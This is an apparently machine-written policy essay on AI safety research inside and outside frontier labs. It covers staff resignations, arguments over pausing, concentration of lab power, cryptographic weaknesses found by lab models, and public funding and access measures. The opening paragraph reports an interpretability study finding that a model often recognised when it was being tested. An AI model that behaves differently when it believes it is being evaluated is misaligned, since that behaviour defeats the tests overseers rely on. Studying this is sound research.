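Researchers inside a lab can study unreleased models and records of how people use released ones, which outsiders generally can't get. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Its researchers had used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In 16% to 26% of the benchmark conversations they examined, they found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% in real use. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison because they had neither the internal activity nor the real conversations.

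Lab researchers also have more compute and more influence over products. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from the largest safety donor to a job at Anthropic designing Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Only Anthropic can train Claude to follow such a document, even if someone outside the company writes a better one.

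Safety research has changed products before, but this influence can speed up a company as well as make it safer. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. The method became a standard way to train commercial chatbots, and the number of papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method also made chatbots much more useful, and so helped start the race among AI companies that many safety researchers now want to slow.

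The main argument against working inside a lab is that the company profits from the systems its safety staff are supposed to question. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. He says many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building, but believe that less careful people would replace them if they stopped.

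A company also decides what its researchers may publish. Strauss and colleagues note that even academics who work with a lab often need its approval before publishing. They argue that the companies with the best evidence about their systems have the least reason to publicly study the harms. Outside evaluators who rely on a lab for access can also be limited in what they publish, as when Anthropic cut parts of METR's assessment.

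This control has not stopped staff from speaking about the general danger. When a colleague warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought this open support from current staff set the resignation apart from earlier ones. But a company can more easily tolerate a warning about AI in general than a report of a specific flaw in a model it is about to release.

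### The resignations and Bengio's call

The colleague was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026. He called the company's safety work sincere but thought the pressure to race forced it to cut corners. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, and that his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of frontier labs also called for a slowdown in the following days.

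Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the work that gives models most of their abilities. Losing someone like him may slow a lab's development of new models a little, while losing a safety researcher like Benton may make the lab less careful. Benton planned to join METR because he thinks the public won't support limits on AI development while it can't see what happens inside the companies.

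Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs in an open letter of October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model out. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate the industry in time.

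Bengio wants researchers to join organisations that answer to no shareholders. He founded one, LawZero in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote in a letter that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that it now lacked time and people. The letter is also a recruitment appeal, which is a reason to check its argument carefully. The $200 million is a large sum for safety research outside the labs, but it would have paid for only about nine days of OpenAI's research computing in 2025. LawZero will need either the billions more that Bengio hopes to raise or methods that work without frontier-scale compute.

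Whether a safety researcher should leave an AI lab depends largely on who would replace her. Suppose her work inside the lab is worth 10 points of safety, her replacement's would be worth 8, and her work outside would be worth 3. If she leaves, the lab loses 2 points and she adds 3 elsewhere. If the lab can't replace her, it loses 10. Urging all safety researchers to leave is therefore riskier than one person leaving, because a lab that loses most of its safety-minded staff at once will struggle to find replacements who care as much. But a mass departure might push governments or the companies to act, which a single resignation rarely does.

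Many of the public replies concern a wider idea called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", rather than Bengio's letter. Its supporters want worried employees to quit and companies to stop even if their rivals don't. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the idea in his essay *Against SURA*. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to his reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

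Alexander also wants to keep a third option open, in which safety-minded companies build up a lead and use it to make their systems safe before rivals catch up. That plan requires safety-minded staff to stay at those companies. Decker (2026) defends similar reasoning in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that monitoring and delays cost money, so only a company with a lead can afford them, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and take more risks. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker writes that his views are independent.

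Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that every company can believe it is the responsible one. If they all do, each will speed up to stay ahead of the others, and the safety-minded companies will have helped make the race faster. This is a strong objection to the plan as a general rule. It is weaker when a company's methods really are safer than its rivals', but outsiders can hardly verify that while the methods are secret.

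Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks that resigning while raising the alarm plainly works. The response to Coxon shows that a resignation can attract enormous attention, but it is less clear that the attention has made any lab's models safer.

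Employees could also stay in their jobs and press their company to pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a lab stop its research on making models more capable and move those staff to alignment and products. If the other labs didn't follow, it could resume that research. Safety researchers would keep their access and gain colleagues, and a failed attempt would harm the company much less than stopping permanently. But the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such evidence.

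## What power research capacity gives a company, and the case for concentrating it

Scott Alexander's third option, in which safety-minded companies build a lead, would give those companies power as well as time. Power here means the ability to change other people's options without their consent. Konwinski gives a small example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Users who didn't know about the change couldn't consent to it or switch to another model in response. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, so its power had limits.

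Market share is a poor measure of power. At the end of 2023, products that ran on OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). A year later, OpenAI still led clearly in users and revenue. But ratings from a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers implied that they would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. OpenAI had little power over its customers, who could switch to a competitor and lose little. Competition had also pushed prices down until they barely covered the cost of running the models.

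A company can also have power without selling anything. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery gave organisations everywhere a reason to replace their security software sooner than planned.

### Knowing more than the government

Cryptography keeps data secret and shows who sent it. Anthropic published some of its cryptographic discoveries in November 2026 and withheld others. Governments and the public learned very different amounts in the two cases.

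The published results concern lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem so hard to solve that NIST, the US standards agency, has based several encryption standards on them. These "post-quantum" standards are meant to protect data from future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found a new quantum attack on some lattices, along with other results that support the security of lattice-based systems.

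The attack is important because the number of steps it needs grows relatively slowly as the lattice problem gets larger. If n is the size of each part of the lattice, an attack that takes 2^n steps needs 2^256 steps when n is 256 and 2^512 when n is 512. An attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs only 2^64 and 2^81. Anthropic's attack grows in this slower way, but its formula contains much larger factors that make it useless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more parts, so slower growth in n doesn't directly help an attacker.

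Anthropic had shown the results to several of these cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publishing them, and had also informed the US government. On December 3 NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. That confidence may not last, because CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. But the company's advantage over outside experts did not last long, because they could check the mathematics themselves once they had it.

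People outside the two labs and the US government know much less about the weaknesses in cryptography already in use. On December 2, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries of such weaknesses, which the agencies said did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods. The NSA didn't say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened these methods.

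Britain's cyber agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. He referred questions about the discoverers to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses and promptly reported them to the US government. Outsiders can't check how promptly, because the companies are also withholding the exact discovery dates.

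Outsiders can get some idea of what the companies found from their plans. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. An executive order from June 2026 had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems. The companies may simply be able to move faster than a government, but they may also be hurrying because of what they found.

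The two labs seem to have acted responsibly here, but the US government learned of the weaknesses because the companies told it. Cryptography is also unusually easy for governments to follow, because they have many experts of their own and anyone with enough training can check a proof. Officials who want to know how a chatbot affects its users need the company's records, because a proof can't show them that.

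Legislators increasingly hear about AI from the companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 102 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry witnesses rose from 13% to 37% of the total and became the largest group. The share of academics fell sharply, according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026).

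These figures show who testified before Congress, but not whether lawmakers believed them. Some company witnesses may have been there to answer for something their company did, and it makes sense to question the people with the best information. The risk is that no one else at the hearing can tell when their answers are incomplete. Almost two-thirds of the witnesses came from outside industry, but most of them would have had no access to unreleased models.

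### Leads that reinforce themselves

A lead gives a company more lasting power if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. Korinek and Vipra explain how ordinary economics can cause this. Training a model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers spends $100 per customer, while one with 100 million spends $10. The larger company can charge less, or spend more on its next model. The company can also spread the cost over many markets, because the same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice.

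Talent and data can add to the advantage. Engineers prefer employers with enough compute for the work they want to do. By 2024, 79% of American news sites had blocked the software that OpenAI uses to collect text, so a new lab may be unable to gather material that older labs already have.

A leading company can also weaken its rivals directly. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals, and they agreed. Earlier that year Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and in return signed a $650 million licensing deal with the company.

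Despite these advantages, OpenAI's early lead disappeared quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, including xAI, which reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The paper therefore describes a fiercely competitive market with strong forces that could concentrate it later.

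AI that speeds up AI research could be one of those forces. Let L be the leader's advantage, measured in months of progress. Each month, better AI tools let the leader gain an extra gL, while rivals recover cL by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff and studying its products. The lead then changes by

(g − c)L

each month. With g at 5% and c at 10%, a four-month lead shrinks to about two months in a year. With g at 15%, it grows to about seven. If the leader also halves c by keeping more secrets, the lead grows to almost 13 months. The numbers are invented, but they show that secrecy can matter as much as better tools.

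The public evidence from 2026 doesn't show any one lab moving well ahead of the others. SiliconANGLE reported in April that American and Chinese models were constantly trading places at the top of performance rankings. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models stayed only months behind the best closed ones. Both comparisons cover only released models, but Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within what they call "recent months", which suggests that their unreleased models were also fairly close, at least in this field.

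Further evidence suggests that a few labs are widening their lead over everyone else in money and compute. By mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue more than covered its computing costs, so its customers could pay for more of its research. Even xAI, the fast-rising newcomer of 2024, has rented its first large data centre to Anthropic.

How much AI is speeding up the labs' own research is harder to judge. An internal Claude model made original discoveries about lattices, so such models probably help at least somewhat with AI research. Anthropic made cuts to METR's assessment, so outsiders can't estimate g well even for a lab that METR has examined.

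Korinek and Vipra expect the stakes to be much higher if a lab builds artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The market for such a system could be the whole economy. A company that controlled it would have far more social and political power than market share usually brings.

### Deciding what to publish

Whoever makes a discovery first decides who else learns of it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents. The company told HAWK's designers in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and some companies, and informed the public later. It described several other findings only briefly, hoping to release the details soon.

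Google has tried withholding a method while letting others confirm that it exists. In the spring of 2026, it announced a way for a quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, a common type of encryption, with fewer resources than earlier methods needed. According to extrasmall0, in *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that something is true without revealing why. No one could accuse a lab that did this of inventing a threat, but other researchers still couldn't build on its work or look for a defence against the specific method.

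Labs have good reason to withhold a successful attack until people have had time to protect themselves. They have much less reason to withhold failed attacks, which are evidence that a system is safe. If 20% of encryption systems have a serious flaw, and a lab's model would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a system that survives its attack has less than a 5% chance of being flawed. Someone who doesn't know about the test must still assume 20%. CIRG therefore asks labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

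The timing of an announcement also matters to people outside cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that after a week of confusing warnings, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. Even cybersecurity experts had trouble working out how serious the threat was.

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on these decisions about what to disclose and when. That limits the companies' power, but it gives none to other governments or to the people whose data is at risk, who have to trust what the two companies and the US government decide.

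### The case for fewer labs

Some people who take these dangers seriously still prefer only a few labs. Konwinski argues against concentration but accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore seem reasonable.

An invented example shows the appeal of concentrating research. A regulator has 100 inspectors. Each lab, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of leaking a dangerous method in a given year and a 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down.

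| Number of labs | Inspectors per lab | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that every lab keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 50 | 10% | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 23% | 59% |
| 20 | 5 | 64% | 12% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | Less than 0.01% |

Easier supervision is the most convincing of these advantages. The US government could work directly with the two labs that had found weaknesses in current cryptography, and eight large technology companies publicly backed the NSA's call for faster upgrades the day it was made. If hundreds of labs had been able to find the same weaknesses, some might have told nobody.

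Critics can reply that a few very powerful labs may be harder to control than many weak ones, because the government comes to depend on them. The June 2026 withdrawal shows that the government can still stop a leading lab from offering its best models, but Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. A government would hesitate much longer before suspending the only advanced model in the country.

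Supervision is therefore an argument for a few labs, but hardly for a single one. Going from 100 labs to five gives the regulator 20 inspectors for each instead of one. Going from five to one gives it still more, but takes away its chance to compare what different labs report. When two labs find the same kind of weakness separately, the government can check each account against the other. (This works only if the labs haven't agreed beforehand on what to say.)

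A different weakness of the argument about leaks is that keeping a method inside one lab doesn't stop someone else from discovering it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing dangerous results, but doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to a few labs or one country. She is a Turing Award winner and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Google's withheld method may be an example of such a discovery. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that outsiders had reconstructed it by early June, about two months after Google's announcement.

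Defenders of secrecy can answer that even a two-month delay is useful. A company can fix many software faults in that time, although replacing the encryption in millions of devices takes years. A delay helps most when people are already preparing a defence, which is a reason to keep particular findings secret for a limited period. A university with secure enough computers could do that too.

The table also assumes that each additional lab adds a separate risk. If leaks depend mostly on how many people know a secret, merging five labs without dismissing anyone does little to reduce the risk. It may also make a theft worse, since a thief who gets into the merged lab can take all five labs' secrets at once.

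Large labs can also afford safety work that smaller ones can't. If proper testing and monitoring cost $500 million a year, that would be half the revenue of a company that makes $1 billion, but 1% of the revenue of one that makes $50 billion. Some of this work is useful to every developer, so one lab could pay for it and publish the results. But each new model needs its own tests, so a hundred developers would have to pay for at least a hundred sets of tests.

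A company that can afford foundational research may still not fund it, and Joe Benton blames competition for the shortfall. A single dominant lab would not face that pressure, but dissatisfied customers and worried employees would have no competitor to go to. Its safety would depend on its leaders' judgement and on whatever the government could enforce.

Konwinski adds that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. A few labs with large safety budgets might all miss the same problem. Supporters of concentration can reply that even if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, outsiders can still look for mistakes in them, just as people can criticise an aeroplane without building one. But outsiders would need enough access to the models, whether the labs give it voluntarily or are made to.

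The last argument for concentration is that fewer rivals will race less. Two labs can agree to slow down more easily than 20 can, and each can more easily check that the other is keeping its promise. Frontier companies have already made some commitments together. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told them to act responsibly, as they had promised in what he called the White House Accord.

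But even two labs can race, and the race may be fiercest when they are closely matched. In November 2024, each of the four top-ranked labs had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after another lab took first place. Reducing the number of labs from 20 to four would make an agreement more likely, but without one, those four might race just as hard.

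A single lab with a long lead could slow down without being overtaken. A lab that is only four months ahead, though, can spend at most four months on extra precautions, and less if it isn't sure how far behind its rivals are. To build a longer lead, it would first have to race harder than everyone else, and its rivals could reason the same way, as Buterin objected. Merging the labs within one country could avoid that race there, but foreign competitors would remain, as Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

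### Research and deployment

The arguments for concentration mostly concern research, but many fears about powerful AI companies concern deployment, or running the systems that other people use. Either can be concentrated without the other. Meta alone did the research behind its Llama models, but almost anyone could run them once it gave them away. At the end of 2023, Microsoft received 30% of spending on generative AI through products that ran on models OpenAI had developed.

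Secret discoveries and self-reinforcing leads come mainly from concentrated research. Tests of unreleased models revealed the weaknesses in current cryptography, so a more competitive chatbot market wouldn't by itself have changed who knew about them. A lab such as Safe Superintelligence could gain this kind of power before it had any customers.

Concentrated deployment leads to high prices, sudden loss of access, and faults that affect millions of people at once. If nearly every hospital and bank used the same model, having ten excellent labs would do little to protect them from a fault in it. Concentrated deployment also leaves one company with most of the records of how people use AI.

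Control of research and control of products can also strengthen each other. Customers' money pays for research, and a company can use its control of a product to protect its research lead, as Anthropic's abandoned policy on competing AI systems would have done. But the safety case for concentrating research doesn't extend to deployment in general. Keeping a dangerous method secret may require limiting how many people know it, but it doesn't require limiting how many companies sell ordinary products such as translation software.

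## Which public measures would address which problem

Grants and publicly funded computing would help many outside researchers, but neither would let them examine a frontier lab's newest model or learn how people use it. Rules giving them access to models and usage data could do that, but wouldn't fund salaries. A government therefore has to decide which shortage to relieve before choosing a measure.

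| Measure | Problem it could reduce | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Too little money for work that mostly benefits others | Closed models and records of their use |
| Public computing | Too few chips for large or repeated experiments | Closed models, secret methods, the pay gap |
| Access rules | Companies' control over who may study their systems | Outsiders' lack of money and chips |
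| Endowed or state-run institutes | Researchers' fear of offending a funder | The chip shortage, unless the budget is enormous |
| Company levies | Too little public money | The choice of what to spend it on |

### Grants and professorships

Grants are the obvious way to address the underinvestment that spillovers cause. They best suit learning theory, replication and independent measurement, and much of that work needs few chips. However, the evidence that such subsidies are worth their cost comes from studies of research in general rather than of AI research.

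American proposals have been much larger than American budgets. Klyman and colleagues note that the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence, and that a bipartisan group of senators adopted the figure. That is more than three and a half times NSF's entire budget for 2026.

Project grants don't stop professors from leaving for industry. Brookings recommends a programme like the Canada Research Chairs, which gives selected academics extra salary and research money. Matching industry's offers would be too expensive. In 2021, top earners in AI made about $1.5 million a year more in industry than in universities, so closing the gap for 500 professors would cost more than $750 million a year. A chair can therefore keep only people who would accept lower pay in return for choosing their own research questions.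 Brookings also suggests admitting more foreign researchers, which would cost the government little and give universities more people to hire.

Public money may displace private money. If a lab would have spent $6 million on a question but drops it because a $10 million grant covers the same work, the grant adds only $4 million of research. The public still gains if the grant holder publishes an answer that the lab would have kept secret. Grants can also raise salaries without adding much research if they only help universities compete for the same few experts, which is a reason to spend more of the money on training new ones. Displacement is least likely for theorems and replications, because companies fund so few of them.

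### Public computers

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

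The permanent version of NAIRR has a small budget so far. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre (Bruch, 2026), which will run NAIRR's website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data. The money can't pay for research or new infrastructure, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids. The chips therefore have to come from other budgets or from companies. The operations centre will get $7 million a year, whereas in 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for NAIRR as a whole, or about $433 million a year.

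The number of projects shows demand, but not how much research NAIRR made possible, because some of the researchers might have found computing time elsewhere. NSF could find out by comparing what applicants who narrowly won an allocation and those who narrowly missed one had published two or three years later.

European governments have bought their own supercomputers. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 with 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. The British government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. JUPITER, a European machine in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 such chips. Its budget is about €500 million, including six years of running costs. Researchers from many sciences share JUPITER, so AI projects get only part of it.

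Switzerland's National Supercomputing Centre offers a convenient size for a comparison. Klyman and colleagues reported in December 2024 that it had more than 10,000 H100s available to academics. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI had

1,743,000 / 10,000 ≈ 174

times as much compute. Over the estimate's whole range, the ratio runs from 125 to 219. If OpenAI used half its compute for research and development, its researchers had about 87 times as much as all the Swiss centre's users together.

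Even so, 10,000 chips are enough for a good deal of research.

| Research | On a machine with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model of about 7 billion parameters with one thing changed | Easy: 100 chips need about a week |
| Reading and altering the internal computations of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters | Easy: each copy needs at least 13 chips |
| One training run of 10^26 operations | Barely: the whole machine needs almost a year |
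| The hundreds of large experiments behind a frontier model | Impossible |
| Studying the internals of a closed model | Impossible without the company's permission, however many chips there are |

The first row uses the estimate by Khandelwal and colleagues that such a model would take 170 days on four GPUs, or 680 GPU-days. The third row assumes that the chips run at a third of their peak speed. Training ten versions of a small model, each on slightly different data, would use a tenth of the machine for a week and could answer the kind of question that took three years to answer for CLIP. The machine would still be too small to test methods that help only at the largest scale.

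How a public centre divides its chips matters almost as much as how many it has. If 800 projects shared the Swiss machine evenly, each would get about 12 chips, which is three times what a typical academic has but not quite enough to load a trillion-parameter model. A centre that gave 20 teams 500 chips each could support much more ambitious work, but it would have to turn nearly everybody else away. NSF is funding regional hubs partly to spread access beyond the largest research universities.

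Critics also object that public computing subsidises the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and a programme that rents computing time will often rent it from a hyperscaler. The subsidy is a minor worry. Even if all of the $433 million a year in the 2023 plan had gone to such companies, it would have equalled less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone plans to spend on compute in 2026. Dependence on these companies is more serious, because a company that donates computing time can stop donating it. A university or government that owns its machine avoids this risk, though it will probably still have to buy the chips from Nvidia.

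### Access to models, information and records

Companies provide most access to closed models voluntarily, and researchers often can't tell how long it will last. A negotiated agreement could fix this at little expense, though a company could refuse to sign one. The agreement might guarantee access for two years, several months' warning before the company retires a model, and the right to publish without the company's approval.

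A law can require companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. This procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers already had a simpler right to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that right.

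The fine against X shows that a government can enforce researchers' access, though the law had applied to X for more than two years by then. The law covers a chatbot only if the Commission classes it as a very large platform or search engine, and it was written for data about users and content. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal computations or learn what it was trained on would need a different rule. Access rules cost the public little beyond the staff who vet applications, and the companies bear much of the expense.

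Wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, and a model that helps a biologist find a vaccine may also help someone make a toxin. But a researcher doesn't need her own copy for most experiments. She could send her code to the lab, which would run it on its own machines and return only the results. The lab would see her experiment before anyone else did and might have to approve it, so the added security would reduce her independence. A public computing centre could hold the weights instead, if it could protect them as well as the lab does.

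Opening older models to researchers is a safer way to begin. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so anyone with enough chips can already do most of what a year-old closed model can do, unless that model was unusually good at something like biology or hacking. A rule that opened year-old models to approved researchers would therefore add little danger. It would let them check what a company said about those models at release, but not its claims about its newest model.

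Sharing records of chatbot use with researchers raises a privacy problem. Instead, a researcher could choose a question, such as how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm, and an auditor could watch the company count the cases, so no conversation would leave the company. The researcher would have to trust the auditor, but would learn something the company might never have chosen to count.

### The frontier AI bills before Congress

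American legislators have concentrated on giving official testers access to advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER leave the testing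 to independent verification organisations. In September, before introducing his bill, Schiff called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

With any of the three, somebody outside the company would therefore examine its newest models. The public would then depend less on what labs choose to reveal. Grants and public computers could not reduce that dependence as much.

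Academics would benefit mainly from what companies had to publish. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a public report on each new frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Companies could redact trade secrets and information that might endanger security. Those redactions could easily include the training details that researchers most want. Reports of serious incidents would go to a Commerce Department official and to state attorneys general who asked for them.

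The proposals would do much less for research capacity. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would pay for grants or chips, let a university study a closed model's weights, or give researchers records of how people use chatbots. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. The announcement does not mention research funding or access for academics. A university group might become a licensed verifier under one of the other two bills, but it would then spend its time on legally required tests rather than its own research questions.

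The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, also covered education and research, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). When they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, they kept only the part on overseeing frontier AI, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Support for research is now in other bills. H.R. 8516, which is before the U.S. Congress, has sections on NAIRR, prize competitions for AI research and research grants, and a bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has a title on NAIRR. Congress could easily pass strict rules for the labs without supporting the researchers who might check whether those rules work.

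In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warned that a testing requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can keep up with every frontier release. It added that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

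Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. But an auditor that a company hires has the same reason as any other contractor to avoid offending it.

### Institutes that nobody can easily close

An access law or a grant programme lasts only as long as the government supports it. An endowed institute gets its money at the start and runs on the investment income, so later governments and donors have much less control over it.

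In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute think tank in Washington, proposes a new institute to work out whether and how anyone should govern the development of frontier AI. The RAND Corporation did similar work in the early years of nuclear weapons, when it developed ideas such as second-strike capability. The new institute, which nobody has yet funded, would have an endowment of $250 million, a budget of about $12 million a year and 14 resident scholars, including economists, computer scientists and experts in international relations.

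Wallsten suggests that two or three frontier labs and one or two foundations pay to start the institute, and that the endowment follow once the early research has proved valuable. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no way to take their money back. The institute would also be based away from political capitals, so that its scholars would have fewer reasons to please the people they study.

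Wallsten's design responds to what happened to earlier institutes. The US AI Safety Institute began with $10 million, and within about 18 months the government had renamed it CAISI and changed its mission. The Commerce Secretary called its earlier work "censorship". Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although outside donors had been willing to pay for it. The Partnership on AI depends largely on technology companies, and he thinks this draws it towards consensus and away from findings that would embarrass those companies.

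His example of Britain's AI Safety Institute is weaker. He counts it as another casualty because the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its scope in 2025. But its £100 million budget was more than ten times the American institute's, and it and its related programmes became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. The changes show that ministers can steer a state institute, but they don't show that the institute has stopped being useful.

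Political control is still a real drawback of giving the job to the state. The Commerce Department, which would run the new regulator under all three bills, changed the AI Safety Institute's mission and ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026. If it also housed most of the country's independent evaluators, one hostile secretary could silence them all. Several institutes with different funders would be safer. Klyman and colleagues want governments to back new academic institutions modelled partly on RAND and the national laboratories. These could work alongside an endowed institute.

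An endowment has limits too. To pay $12 million a year forever, $250 million has to earn 4.8% a year after inflation. At 3%, the money would run out in about 33 years, though that is still a very long time for an AI research group to have a secure budget. Wallsten admits that the founders also have a lasting influence because they choose the first trustees and director.

A bigger weakness is that the institute would have no special access to models or training data. Wallsten considers this an advantage because its scholars wouldn't need to stay on good terms with a lab to do their work. They could study competition between countries or the history of arms control without such access. But he also wants a yearly assessment of whether the labs' safety frameworks change what they do. Scholars who can't see why a lab delayed one model and released another would have trouble telling whether the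 framework made any difference. They would need the kind of access that the labs gave METR, or a law requiring labs to provide it.

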